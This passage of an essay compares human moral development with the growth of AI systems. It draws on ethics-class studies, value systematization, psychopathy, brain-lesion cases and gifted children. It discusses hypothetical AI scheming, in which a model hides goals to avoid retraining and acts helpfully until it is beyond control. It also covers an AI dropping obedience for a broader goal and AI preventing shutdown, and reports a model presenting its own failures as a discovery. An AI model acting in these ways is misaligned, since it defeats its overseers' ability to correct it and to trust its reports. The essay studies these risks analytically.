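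*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) tested whether graphic footage of factory farms could have moved the students more than the argument did. In this study, 730 more students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, but only half of them saw a video of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 percent, with no clear difference between students who saw the video and those who didn't. This makes it more likely that the reading and discussion caused these changes. But the purchase figures come from only 113 students, and this study had no randomly assigned control group like the charity group in the first one. It instead compared the 113 with 226 students who hadn't had the lesson. Those students' meat purchases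 stayed about the same, but they may have differed from the 113 in other ways.

Cokelet, quoted in Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, sees the first study as evidence that reason can be "in the driver's seat for some people." That seems fair, as long as the claim is limited to some people. The researchers chose meat as the topic partly because students' opinions about it vary and are probably unstable, so an equally good argument against something the students cared about deeply might have had less effect. The students probably already disliked cruelty, since few could have learned to in a 50-minute discussion, and the argument led them to apply that value to their choices in the cafeteria. If so, this is also a case of the kind of value generalization the optimists need.

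The change could be short-lived, since most of these purchases took place within weeks of the class. Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* summarizes a separate experiment, in which students heard a 50-minute lecture on how meat affects health and the climate. Records of almost 50,000 purchases showed a modest shift towards plant-based food, and a 2023 follow-up found that it had lasted three years. The students' concern for their own health may explain part of the shift.

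A single class may change what students buy, but professors who study ethics for a living behaved much like their colleagues in a survey by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014). The survey covered 573 American professors, roughly a third of them ethicists, a third other philosophers and a third from other departments. Sixty percent of the ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the professors in other fields. But 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the professors in other fields. The ethicists also voted and answered students' emails about as often as their colleagues did.

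These professors had apparently revised their beliefs more than their behavior. A difference between professions can't show what studying ethics causes, because the people who choose the subject may have started out different. Still, there is little sign here that decades of skilled reflection make people act better. Schwitzgebel suggests that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. If he is right, a philosopher who comes to think that everyone behaves worse than they should can go on behaving like everyone else. Such a gap between belief and behavior is reassuring if you worry that an AI will argue itself into something monstrous and act on it, but much less so if you hope it will notice and correct its own faults.

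### Value systematization

A person's values can also change when she tries to make them consistent, without anyone arguing against them. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, called this value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compared it with science, where a new theory can explain several older ones. His main example was utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much well-being as possible.

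A hypothetical six-year-old, Maya, loves her dog Biscuit, cries when a car hits the neighbor's cat and worries about a pigeon with a bad foot. She also likes chicken nuggets. At 15 she asks what these feelings have in common. One possible answer is that she cares about animals she has met. Another is that suffering is bad, whoever suffers. The second also fits how she feels about people and doesn't depend on whom she happens to meet, so she adopts it and stops eating chicken nuggets. Her parents taught her to be gentle with one dog, and they may be proud that she has extended the lesson to billions of chickens they never mentioned.

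Then Biscuit needs an operation that costs $4,000. Suppose the same money, given to a campaign against battery cages, would spare 2,000 hens from a year of misery. Even if Maya thinks a hen's suffering matters only a hundredth as much as Biscuit's, the hens count for as much as 20 Biscuits. Her principle began as a summary of feelings that included her love for Biscuit, but it now overrides that love and implies that she should let him die.

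Most people in Maya's position would pay for the operation and decide that the principle needs an exception. Every reasoner has to give up either some simplicity or some of the original values, and Ngo's account doesn't say that everyone must choose simplicity. The outcome could also depend on chance. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers familiar moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and it also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. So two people with Maya's feelings might end up with different principles because one of them happened to think about the pigeon first.

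Systematization also complicates Pope's claim that a person who loves dogs, if given great power over the future, would be very unlikely to erase them. The legal scholar Gary Francione lives with rescued dogs and clearly loves them. He also argues that people should stop breeding domesticated animals, including pets, because he thinks it is wrong to bring creatures into the world to be property. If everyone followed his principle, the dogs alive today would get excellent care, but no more would be bred after them. Hardly any dog lovers agree with him, so Pope's claim still describes what usually happens, but the exception is someone who takes his concern for animals more seriously than most people do.

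People may stop short of such conclusions because they have little time to think about consistency and because friends would object. A very capable AI might go further. Ngo worries that an AI could start with several ordinary values, such as honesty and obedience, and come to see them as parts of some broader goal. It might then drop obedience wherever it conflicted with that goal. The AI need not have had a bad value at any point, and it could sincerely describe the result as a better understanding of what its developers taught it.

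Anthropic's approach to Claude leaves room for revision in some areas but not in others. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values the company intends Claude to have, and the company also uses it in training. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Rozenshtein (2026) counts at least 14 competing values that Claude has to weigh with its own judgment, and only seven absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons of mass destruction. Askell has explained the prohibitions partly as protection against someone persuasive enough to argue Claude out of its ethics.

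On those seven points, Anthropic wants Claude to behave like Haidt's students, who kept their verdict after losing the argument. That is sensible where a mistake could kill millions of people and where a clever argument for breaking a rule is more likely to be wrong than the rule is. It also means that if one of the seven rules is mistaken, Claude is meant to keep following it, at least until Anthropic rewrites it. On everything else, Anthropic is relying on Claude to revise its views well, which Rozenshtein says nobody yet knows how to train an AI to do.

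## Clinical cases: psychopathy and frontal brain damage

Skill at moral reasoning is of little use to someone who doesn't care what is right. Maya's argument about suffering led her to stop eating chicken nuggets because it began with sympathy she already felt. Most people who can tell right from wrong also care about it to some degree, so it is hard to tell how much caring depends on understanding. Researchers have therefore studied people who may have one without the other, mainly offenders with psychopathy and patients with damage to the front of the brain.

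### Psychopathy and intelligence

Psychopathy is a cluster of lasting personality traits, including callousness, deceit, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse. The standard measure is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. North American researchers usually call someone who scores 30 or more a psychopath, though the traits vary by degree and have no natural cutoff. Antisocial personality disorder is a broader diagnosis that depends more on behavior, and only a small subset of people who meet its criteria score as psychopaths.

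Research has found little relationship between psychopathy and intelligence. In *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) combined 105 correlations between psychopathy and IQ and found an average of −0.07. At that correlation, someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would have an IQ about one point below average. An earlier review of 48 samples, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, had found no consistent link. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped the modern concept of psychopathy, thought a psychopath was "usually more clever than the average person" (quoted in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*), but he was generalizing from his own patients.

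The small overall figure conceals differences between the four groups of traits that the PCL-R measures:

| Traits | Correlation with IQ (Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal: charm, grandiosity, manipulation | 0.14 |
| Affective: callousness, lack of remorse | −0.16 |
| Lifestyle: impulsiveness, lack of long-term goals | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Antisocial: early behavior problems, crime | −0.12 (not significant) |

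Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, got almost the same overall result, −0.075, from data on 34,253 people, but found no link between intelligence and the interpersonal traits. Michels also obtained the raw data from seven studies. Most showed correlations of around −0.1 separately, but when he pooled all 966 people, the correlation was −0.32. He suspects that each study covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. But pooling can create a correlation if one prison holds people with lower IQs and higher psychopathy scores than another.

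Another weakness of prison samples is that they leave out anyone clever enough not to get caught. But if the correlation of −0.07 is roughly right, intelligence offers little protection against psychopathy. If both traits follow bell curves, about 23 people in 1,000 would score at least two standard deviations above average on psychopathy, compared with about 15 in 1,000 among people with IQs over 130.

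### Whether psychopathic offenders know right from wrong

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether 10 psychopathic and 10 other offenders distinguished harmful acts, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pajamas to school, as small children do. The psychopathic offenders drew less of a distinction. Oddly, they treated the breaches of convention as seriously as the harmful acts, perhaps to impress the people who would decide on their release.

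In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) told 109 offenders that half the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to sort the list, so they could not simply call everything wrong. IQ predicted how well the offenders did, but total psychopathy scores did not. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that telling people how the list divides makes the test easier. He also notes that intelligence explained 54 percent of the variation in answers, and that offenders with more of the affective traits of psychopathy did worse. A clever offender may work out how other people use the word "wrong" without feeling anything about the acts.

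Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal convictions, all in the Netherlands. Members of all three groups were more willing to sacrifice one person by flipping a switch than by pushing him, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups. The psychopathic offenders also showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a stressful task, unlike the others, so they apparently gave ordinary answers despite unusually flat emotions. (The US Office of Research Integrity later found that Hauser had committed misconduct in other research, on monkeys.)

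The title claims more than the experiment can show. With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more between them and the men without convictions. It also used dilemmas on which ordinary people disagree, which are a strange test of whether someone knows right from wrong. The psychopathic offenders were also not unusually intelligent. The researchers had IQ scores for seven of them, and the average was about 82.

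A larger body of evidence points in a similar direction. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined studies of 4,376 people and found a correlation of only 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even 0.14 may be too high. The paper also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of a moral deficit, although many philosophers would defend that choice. The correlation was stronger when researchers asked people what matters to them morally. People with higher psychopathy scores gave less weight to whether someone gets hurt (a correlation of −0.26).

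Some narrower deficits may be real. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 others and found that the groups differed only on accidents, which the psychopathic offenders judged more leniently. They seemed to give less weight to the victim's injury when nobody had intended it. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathic traits affected judgments about frightening people but had little effect on judgments about injuring them. People can learn from others that causing injury is wrong, but they may need to share a victim's distress to see why threats are wrong.

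Several studies separate what people judge to be right from what they would do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that French students with more psychopathic traits differed from others in the choices they said they would make, but not in what they called acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that a study of American online workers found differences in both personal standards and beliefs about what society accepts. Juvenile offenders seem to have broader moral abnormalities than psychopathic adults. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology offers two possible reasons: moral reasoning matures with age, or people get better at presenting themselves well. If the second is right, some psychopathic teenagers learn to give better answers as they grow up without coming to care more.

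### Damage in adulthood

People with psychopathy may never have developed concern for others. Brain injuries in adulthood are a more direct test of whether values persist, because the patient has usually had decades to acquire them.

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known case in 1985. Their patient, EVR, was a successful accountant, married with children, when he had surgery at 35 to remove a tumor behind his forehead. The surgeons also had to remove much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps to connect emotion with decisions. Afterwards he went into business with a man of doubtful reputation, against the advice of his family and friends, and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs and divorced twice. He could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing restaurants' menus and seating plans. Yet his IQ remained in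 the superior range, and he did so well on standard tests that people suspected him of faking his difficulties.

Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested what EVR knew about social life. He could suggest sensible responses to awkward situations and predict their consequences, and he reasoned about Kohlberg's dilemmas at stages 4 to 5, as high as most adults get. His social knowledge and moral reasoning were almost entirely intact on these tests, but they no longer guided how he lived.

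But EVR didn't become cruel, and he harmed himself most. He struggled even to choose a restaurant, so he may have had trouble acting on any of his values, and his case can't show that he had stopped caring about other people. An experiment by Ian Krajbich and colleagues (2009) comes closer to showing that damage to this region reduces concern for others. Six patients with such damage played games in which they could share money or repay a partner's trust. They gave less than healthy people did and were less trustworthy, although they had normal expectations of what others would do. Their choices were no more erratic, so general confusion doesn't explain the difference.

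This damage does change some moral judgments. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with it and found that most of their judgments were normal, but they were much more willing than other people to approve of acts such as pushing one man to his death to save five. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people who sweat more when considering such acts are less likely to endorse them, and patients with this damage endorse them without that response.

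Studies of dementia have larger samples. The behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys frontal and temporal regions of the brain, often starting in a person's fifties or sixties. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues (2015) reviewed the records of 2,397 patients at a specialist clinic in California. Of the 171 patients with this form of dementia, 64 (37 percent) had broken the law during their illness, compared with 42 of the 545 (8 percent) with Alzheimer's disease. The offenses included theft, traffic violations and unwanted sexual advances. Alzheimer's patients often lose more of their memory, so forgetting the rules is unlikely to explain the difference, but failing self-control could explain some of it.

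One case suggests the change can be reversible. In 2003 Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old teacher with no history of such behavior who began collecting child sexual abuse images and made sexual advances toward his young stepdaughter. He knew throughout that this was wrong, but the knowledge did not stop him. Surgeons found and removed a large tumor pressing on his frontal lobe, and the behavior stopped. It returned when the tumor grew back and stopped again after another operation.

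### Damage in childhood

Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had suffered damage to the same region before they were old enough to learn moral rules. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a car at 15 months, and the other was a 23-year-old man who had a tumor removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings turned out well. Both had normal intelligence, but they lied and stole from childhood on, and neither showed guilt. The woman had a baby and was dangerously insensitive to its needs.

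Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about right and wrong. When Anderson's team gave them dilemmas like Kohlberg's, they thought mostly about avoiding punishment, as a child under ten might. They had presumably been corrected more often than their siblings, since they got into more trouble, but it hadn't worked. Of the human evidence, their cases come closest to Yudkowsky's detached lever, because they had a good upbringing but lacked the brain machinery that normally responds to it.

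Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) studied a larger group, but still only eight people injured during childhood or adolescence. These eight were more willing than others to endorse breaking a rule or hurting somebody for their own benefit. People injured as adults rejected such acts about as often as healthy people did. These results fit an unusual pattern in brain injury described in *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, in which earlier damage to this region impairs general cognition less but moral reasoning more.

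The authors of *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* consider two explanations for it.

The report suggests that distant parts of the brain may need signals from this region to develop normally. People injured later may also be able to draw on what they learned before the injury.

*Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* notes that early damage may become apparent only when the brain has matured further and social life has become more demanding. Parents make most of a small child's decisions, so a missing capacity to care about consequences may go unnoticed.

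These cases suggest that people need their emotional systems to acquire moral knowledge but can keep much of that knowledge without them. Many of the adults who lost those systems behaved worse even though they knew roughly what they had always known, which suggests that concern for others needs continuing support from the emotions that helped to form it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same damage also disrupts planning and self-control. A person might still care about his family but be unable to turn that concern into a sensible decision.

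### What striking cases leave out

Doctors seldom publish cases of patients whose behavior stays the same after brain surgery, so the published record overrepresents those who turn to crime. Ryan Darby and colleagues (2018) collected 17 published cases in which criminal behavior followed a brain lesion. The lesions were in different places, so the researchers used a map of connections in healthy brains to find which regions each damaged area is normally connected to. All 17 lesion sites were connected to the same network, and 23 further cases, in which it was less certain that the lesion came before the crimes, showed a similar pattern. The network included regions involved in moral judgment and in weighing the value of choices, but not those most associated with empathy, which makes it less likely that a loss of empathy alone explains these patients' behavior.

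Later studies have mostly identified the brain areas involved more precisely. Dugré and Potvin (2022), in *The origins of evil*, compared the lesions of 17 people who had become antisocial with 143 brain-imaging studies of antisocial behavior. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) sorted people who had become aggressive after a brain injury into two groups by the networks affected. Of the 30 with reported criminal behavior, 25 belonged to the group whose injuries affected the ventromedial network. Another 22 people in that group had become aggressive but had no reported criminal behavior.

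These studies selected people who had behaved badly and then located their lesions, so they can't show how often such lesions lead to bad behavior. To estimate that, researchers have to start with people who have brain injuries, as Jordan Grafman and colleagues (1996) did with 279 American veterans who had suffered penetrating head wounds in Vietnam. Increased aggression was more than three times as common among those with frontal injuries as among uninjured veterans (about 14 percent versus about 4 percent). Still, most men with frontal injuries didn't become more aggressive, and most incidents were arguments rather than assaults.

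Some people do well despite severe frontal damage. Maria Mataró and colleagues (2001) described a Spaniard who, at 21, had an iron spike pass through both frontal lobes. Sixty years later, he had been married for many years, had two children, and had worked in his family's business, though he needed supervision and had trouble planning. He had no history of antisocial behavior. A protective family may have compensated for some of what he lost, or the spike may have spared tissue that EVR lost.

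Nobody has a comparable base rate for injuries in infancy. These two people show that normal intelligence and a good home don't always protect a child from the effects of early brain damage, but two cases are too few to establish how often such damage leads to a life like theirs.

### Two readings for AI

Pessimists see these cases as evidence that intelligence and moral knowledge don't produce concern for others. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. EVR and the psychopathic offenders make it hard to believe that a system will become kind just by becoming clever or well read, though they don't prove the thesis for minds in general. A language model could easily pass Aharoni's test in the way Levy describes, by knowing how people use moral words. According to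 *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, psychopathic traits or their precursors can appear in childhood and remain relatively stable throughout life, so indifference to others can persist as a child grows up, just as kindness can.

Optimists can instead conclude that if ability and concern depend on partly separate systems, ability can grow without disturbing concern. The near-zero correlation between psychopathy and IQ fits this, since more intelligent people would tend to be more psychopathic if intelligence reduced concern for others. Among 292 London boys, those with higher IQs at age eight had, if anything, slightly lower psychopathy scores at 48. Most people also develop normally. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined studies of 11,497 adults from the general population and estimated that 4.5 percent were psychopathic, or 1.2 percent when researchers used the PCL-R.

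This is a fair answer to the claim that greater intelligence destroys good values, but it assumes that the good values are already there. Nearly every child is born with a working ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so developers can't use the low rate of psychopathy to estimate how often a system without one would turn out well. The patients also don't show that an AI needs a copy of this region, since evolution may have found only one of several ways to make a mind care about others.

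None of these people became vastly more intelligent, either. The comparisons cover the ordinary human range of ability, and a correlation between people can't show how one person's concern for others would change if her abilities grew a hundredfold. It is also unclear whether ability and concern separate in a trained network as they do in a brain, since the same parameters can contribute to both.

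If they do separate, the optimists' argument implies a change that damaged an AI's concern for people might leave its abilities untouched. A developer who tested only those abilities would have no more reason to suspect a problem than the people who gave EVR his IQ tests.

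## Whether growing up resembles a jump to superhuman AI

Unlike these patients, every healthy child becomes much more capable. In the argument from childhood, that growth stands in for an AI's growth past human ability. We can judge how similar the two are by comparing the absolute gain in ability, the gain relative to whoever is supervising, and the range of new actions the gain makes possible.

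### How much children gain

IQ scores compare children with others of the same age, so they don't measure a child's growth. An average child scores 100 at six and again at sixteen. Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, is easier to compare across ages because researchers can count the items a person remembers. *Working Memory Capacity as a Dynamic Process* (Simmering and Perone, 2013) collects estimates from 50 papers, including those in the first four rows of this table. For vocabulary, Larry Fenson and colleagues (1994) asked American parents which words their toddlers said, and Marc Brysbaert and colleagues (2016) estimated how many words American adults know.

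| Ability | Younger | Older | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits repeated in order | 5.2 at age 7 | 6.7 at age 15 | 1.3 times |
| Digits repeated backwards | 3.2 at age 7 | 4.8 at age 15 | 1.5 times |
| Taps on a set of blocks, repeated in order | 4.1 at age 7 | 5.6 at age 15 | 1.4 times |
| Colored shapes remembered | 1.9 at age 3 | 3.8 at age 7 | 2 times |
| Words | about 300 at age 2 | about 42,000 at age 20 | 140 times |

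The vocabulary figure overstates the growth, because toddlers understand more words than they say. The memory figures may understate it, because a small gain in capacity can make a large difference to thinking. Someone who can hold two things in mind can compare one pair, while someone who can hold four can compare six. Growth also depends on the task. In one test of recognizing visual patterns, the average score rose from 4.0 in the youngest of three age groups to 14.8 in the oldest.

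Reasoning is harder to put on such a scale, because nobody can say what zero reasoning would be, and twice the score doesn't mean twice the ability. *Estimating multivariate longitudinal trajectories using mixed-effects models with crossed random effects* reports data from a study in which young people, aged about 5 to 19 at the start, took a pattern-completion test up to three times, one or two years apart. The average scores were 21.8, 26.3 and 28.7. The second gain was smaller, but only 70 of the 201 participants took the third test. The scores were also less spread out by then, which suggests that some participants were near the top of the scale.

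Other research confirms that growth slows. *Stuck on the Last* puts the peak of working memory at about age 20, and notes that many studies find adult levels as early as 10 or 11. According to *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems rises until young adulthood, levels off and later declines. Knowledge can keep growing, and *Association of Sedentary Behavior with Brain Structure and Intelligence in Children* places the peak for vocabulary scores in middle adulthood. But Brysbaert estimates that people learn only about 6,000 more words between 20 and 60, or one every two or three days.

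### Catching up and overtaking

Children take about two decades to become roughly as capable as the adults who raised them, and then they more or less stop improving. Their parents' advantage is greatest while they are small and has mostly gone by the time they leave home. Some children end up cleverer than their parents, but they live among millions of people who are as clever as they are. An accountant or a judge can usually work out what happened if one of them cheats a business partner.

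An AI also starts out less able than its supervisors, but nobody knows of anything that would make it stop at their level. In mathematics, AI has already passed them. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on standard approximations is extremely hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that humans apparently still understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She described the proof's central construction as "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help.

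In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 20 months.

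The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is valid even if no person can follow it, but there is no equivalent for values. If an AI proposes a plan for reorganizing a country's hospitals that is too complicated for anyone to follow, no program can certify that patients would be treated kindly. Parents rarely face this problem because they can understand nearly everything a child might do.

### New things to do

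Children become far more able to affect other people as they grow up. A toddler can hit his brother, and 40 years later the same person may be able to close a factory. But much of an adult's power comes from money, legal rights and other people's cooperation, all of which others can take away. Earlier adults have also done nearly everything a new adult can do, and they have made rules about it. For example, traffic laws, car insurance and driving tests already exist when a teenager learns to drive.

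A much more capable AI could do things nobody has done before, so it would have no such rules to follow. It could also do familiar things at a new scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. Skilled people can do this too, but someone could run a thousand copies of the model over a weekend.

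### Children who outgrow their teachers

Gifted children are closer to the AI case, because many of them overtake the people who teach them. In *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values*, Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996) gave 203 adolescents in the top 1 percent of intellectual ability a questionnaire at age 13 and again at 33. The questionnaire measures six values: theoretical (discovering truth), economic, political (power), aesthetic, social (caring about people) and religious. A person can score higher on one value only by scoring lower on others.

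The correlation between scores at 13 and 33 averaged 0.37 across the six values. This means that about 62 of every 100 people who start in the top half on a value are still there 20 years later, compared with 50 by chance. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8 at both ages, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to 0.46, but still only about 65 of the 100 would stay in the top half.

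Lubinski and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the six values at the two ages. The median correlation was 0.39 and the mean was 0.30, which suggests that some people changed much more than the rest. Adults in the Dutch study had a median of 0.70 over 12 years, though they ranked nine values and most were well past adolescence at the start.

A participant's strongest value at 13 was more likely than chance to be their strongest at 33, or closely related to it. But this would give an AI developer little reassurance, because theoretical, economic and political values formed one related cluster. Someone who cared most about truth at 13 and most about power at 33 could therefore count as fairly consistent.

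These results count against the idea that very able people drop their early values altogether, but they also show a lot of change. Because everyone in the study was gifted, it can't show whether high ability made their values more or less stable. It also relied on self-reports, and at 13 the participants had already had most of their moral upbringing. They probably didn't become more able than everyone around them, since many gifted children have gifted parents, and the participants later worked with other able adults. If values changed this much while people became only somewhat more able than their teachers, the study gives optimists little reason to expect stability when the gap in ability is much larger.

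### The eight-year-old heir

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed an analogy in which humans, rather than the AI, are the child. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to help. The child has to hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. Some applicants are "Saints", who want what is best for the child. Others are "Sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. "Schemers" want control of the company for their own purposes.

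The child could ask applicants to explain their strategies, but wouldn't know which strategy was best. Choosing the applicant whose decisions most resembled the child's own would mean running a huge company the way an eight-year-old would. The child could also give several applicants a trial period and keep the one whose results were most pleasing, but a Sycophant or a Schemer could do as well in the trial as a Saint. The child may lose the money before being old enough to see the mistake.

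Cotra is right that the developers of a superhuman AI would have to judge something more capable than themselves, mostly by watching what it does, whereas parents judge someone less capable. The heir in her analogy also can't count on correcting a bad choice later, and neither could people who had given a powerful AI control of important institutions.

She also describes how a Schemer could arise in training, using a hypothetical model that designs drugs. Early on, a better understanding of chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so training happens to produce a model that wants this understanding for its own sake. Later the model becomes capable enough to realize that its developers wanted something else and would retrain it if they knew its goal, so it behaves helpfully until they can no longer control it, then pursues physics. In this example, the wrong values formed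 early and survived a huge gain in capability.

In the analogy, the job applicants arrive as adults with settled motives, whereas a developer works with an AI system from the beginning, when it is weak and easier to correct. The developer could waste this advantage by misjudging what the young system cares about, as in the case of the drug model. Cotra also notes that many optimists think this picture makes AI seem too human. They expect advanced models to work more like tools, or to act from habit, without long-term goals to hide.

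### Small steps and large ones

Optimists reasonably reply that AI doesn't go from toddler to superhuman overnight, so developers never have to trust a system far beyond anything they have tested. They can check each new version, fix the problems they find, and use the trusted version to help check the next. Parents similarly let a child walk to school alone before they let her travel abroad.

Values can have a good chance of surviving many successive versions of an AI. If each new version has a 1 percent chance of losing its predecessor's values, the chance that none of 20 versions loses them is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. If checks catch nine out of ten such failures before release, the chance of getting through all 20 without an undetected failure rises to about 98 percent.

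But this assumes that the checks work as well on the twentieth version as on the first, even though the system has become increasingly capable relative to the people running the checks. It also assumes that values are either kept or lost, when they could drift. If each version agreed with the previous one in 98 percent of difficult moral cases, every version might pass its check. But if the disagreements occurred in different cases each time, agreement with the original could be as low as 60 percent after 20 versions. Developers would notice this only if they also compared new versions with the original.

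AI capabilities may also increase in large steps. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 162, 164 and 166 for three leading models. The next Claude model, Fable 5.2, scored 174, ten points above its predecessor and more than the earlier trend would have predicted, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A method that kept a model's values intact through a two-point gain might fail through a ten-point gain, because more of the system would have changed.

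Even steady progress can have sudden effects. Someone at a dinner in November asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was still several years away. He told them not to be sure of such things anymore, and woke up the next morning to news of the proof. The models didn't necessarily improve much that week, since a small gain can be enough to solve a hard problem. Similarly, an AI could improve gradually for years and then become able to deceive its supervisors or prevent them from switching it off. The supervisors might then have very little time to respond.

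One of the main disagreements Cotra describes is over how much practice developers will get before AI models are powerful enough to decide humanity's future. Optimists expect many chances to work on milder versions of the problem. Pessimists often expect only a couple of years between the first models that truly scheme and models that powerful, compared with the roughly twenty years a parent usually gets.

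### Brilliant at proofs, poor at office work

The models that outdo mathematicians still make mistakes that would get an employee into trouble. Epoch AI tests models on its own work, including designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

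Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent. AI has also improved rapidly at freelance work, from a low level. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of projects to a professional standard when the group released its test, and that Fable 5 later completed 15.8 percent.

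This unevenness makes today's systems look a little like child prodigies. A ten-year-old may beat every adult in town at chess and still need her parents to look after her, and they don't have to play chess well to raise her. As long as models are bad at open-ended work, developers should have more time, because people can catch many of the models' mistakes and a model would struggle to carry out a long, complicated plan against its developers.

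But a prodigy's other abilities catch up to roughly the level of the adults around her. An AI's weaker abilities could pass that level too, each at a different time, so there may be no clear moment when it stops being a child. Its judgment could also lag behind its power. Applying a value well takes judgment, and a well-meaning system that mistakes its own error for a discovery could do a lot of harm, particularly if it is superhuman at something dangerous. The weak spots also matter for the plan to have trusted models check new ones, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. The uneven profile probably makes AI safer for now, but it makes childhood a worse guide to later AI.

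### The growth of civilization

Humanity has gained far more ability than any child does while growing up. Ten thousand years ago, a few million people lived mostly by hunting and gathering. More than eight billion people now share a body of knowledge that none of them could learn in a lifetime, and they can split atoms and edit genes. Unlike a child's growth, this growth didn't level off at the ability of earlier adults, and it kept making possible actions that nobody had rules for.

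Some values have lasted since ancient times. Confucius and the Book of Leviticus both taught versions of the rule that you should treat others as you want to be treated, and people still teach it to their children. But the way people apply such values has changed greatly. An English monk from the year 1200 might be delighted by modern hospitals but appalled that we lend money at interest, allow divorce and tolerate heresy. We might be just as unhappy with how a future AI applied the values we had taught it.

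History also includes many encounters between groups of very unequal power, which are mostly absent from childhood. Europeans with better ships and guns forced about 12.5 million Africans onto slave ships, although their religion taught them to love their neighbors. Later generations drew on the same religion to campaign against slavery, so people did eventually act on the value, but only after centuries of suffering. People's treatment of animals may be a closer parallel to superhuman AI, because the difference in intelligence is larger. Humans now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. But nobody raised humanity to look after animals, so this case is better evidence of how the powerful act when they lack concern for the weak than of whether existing concern fades.

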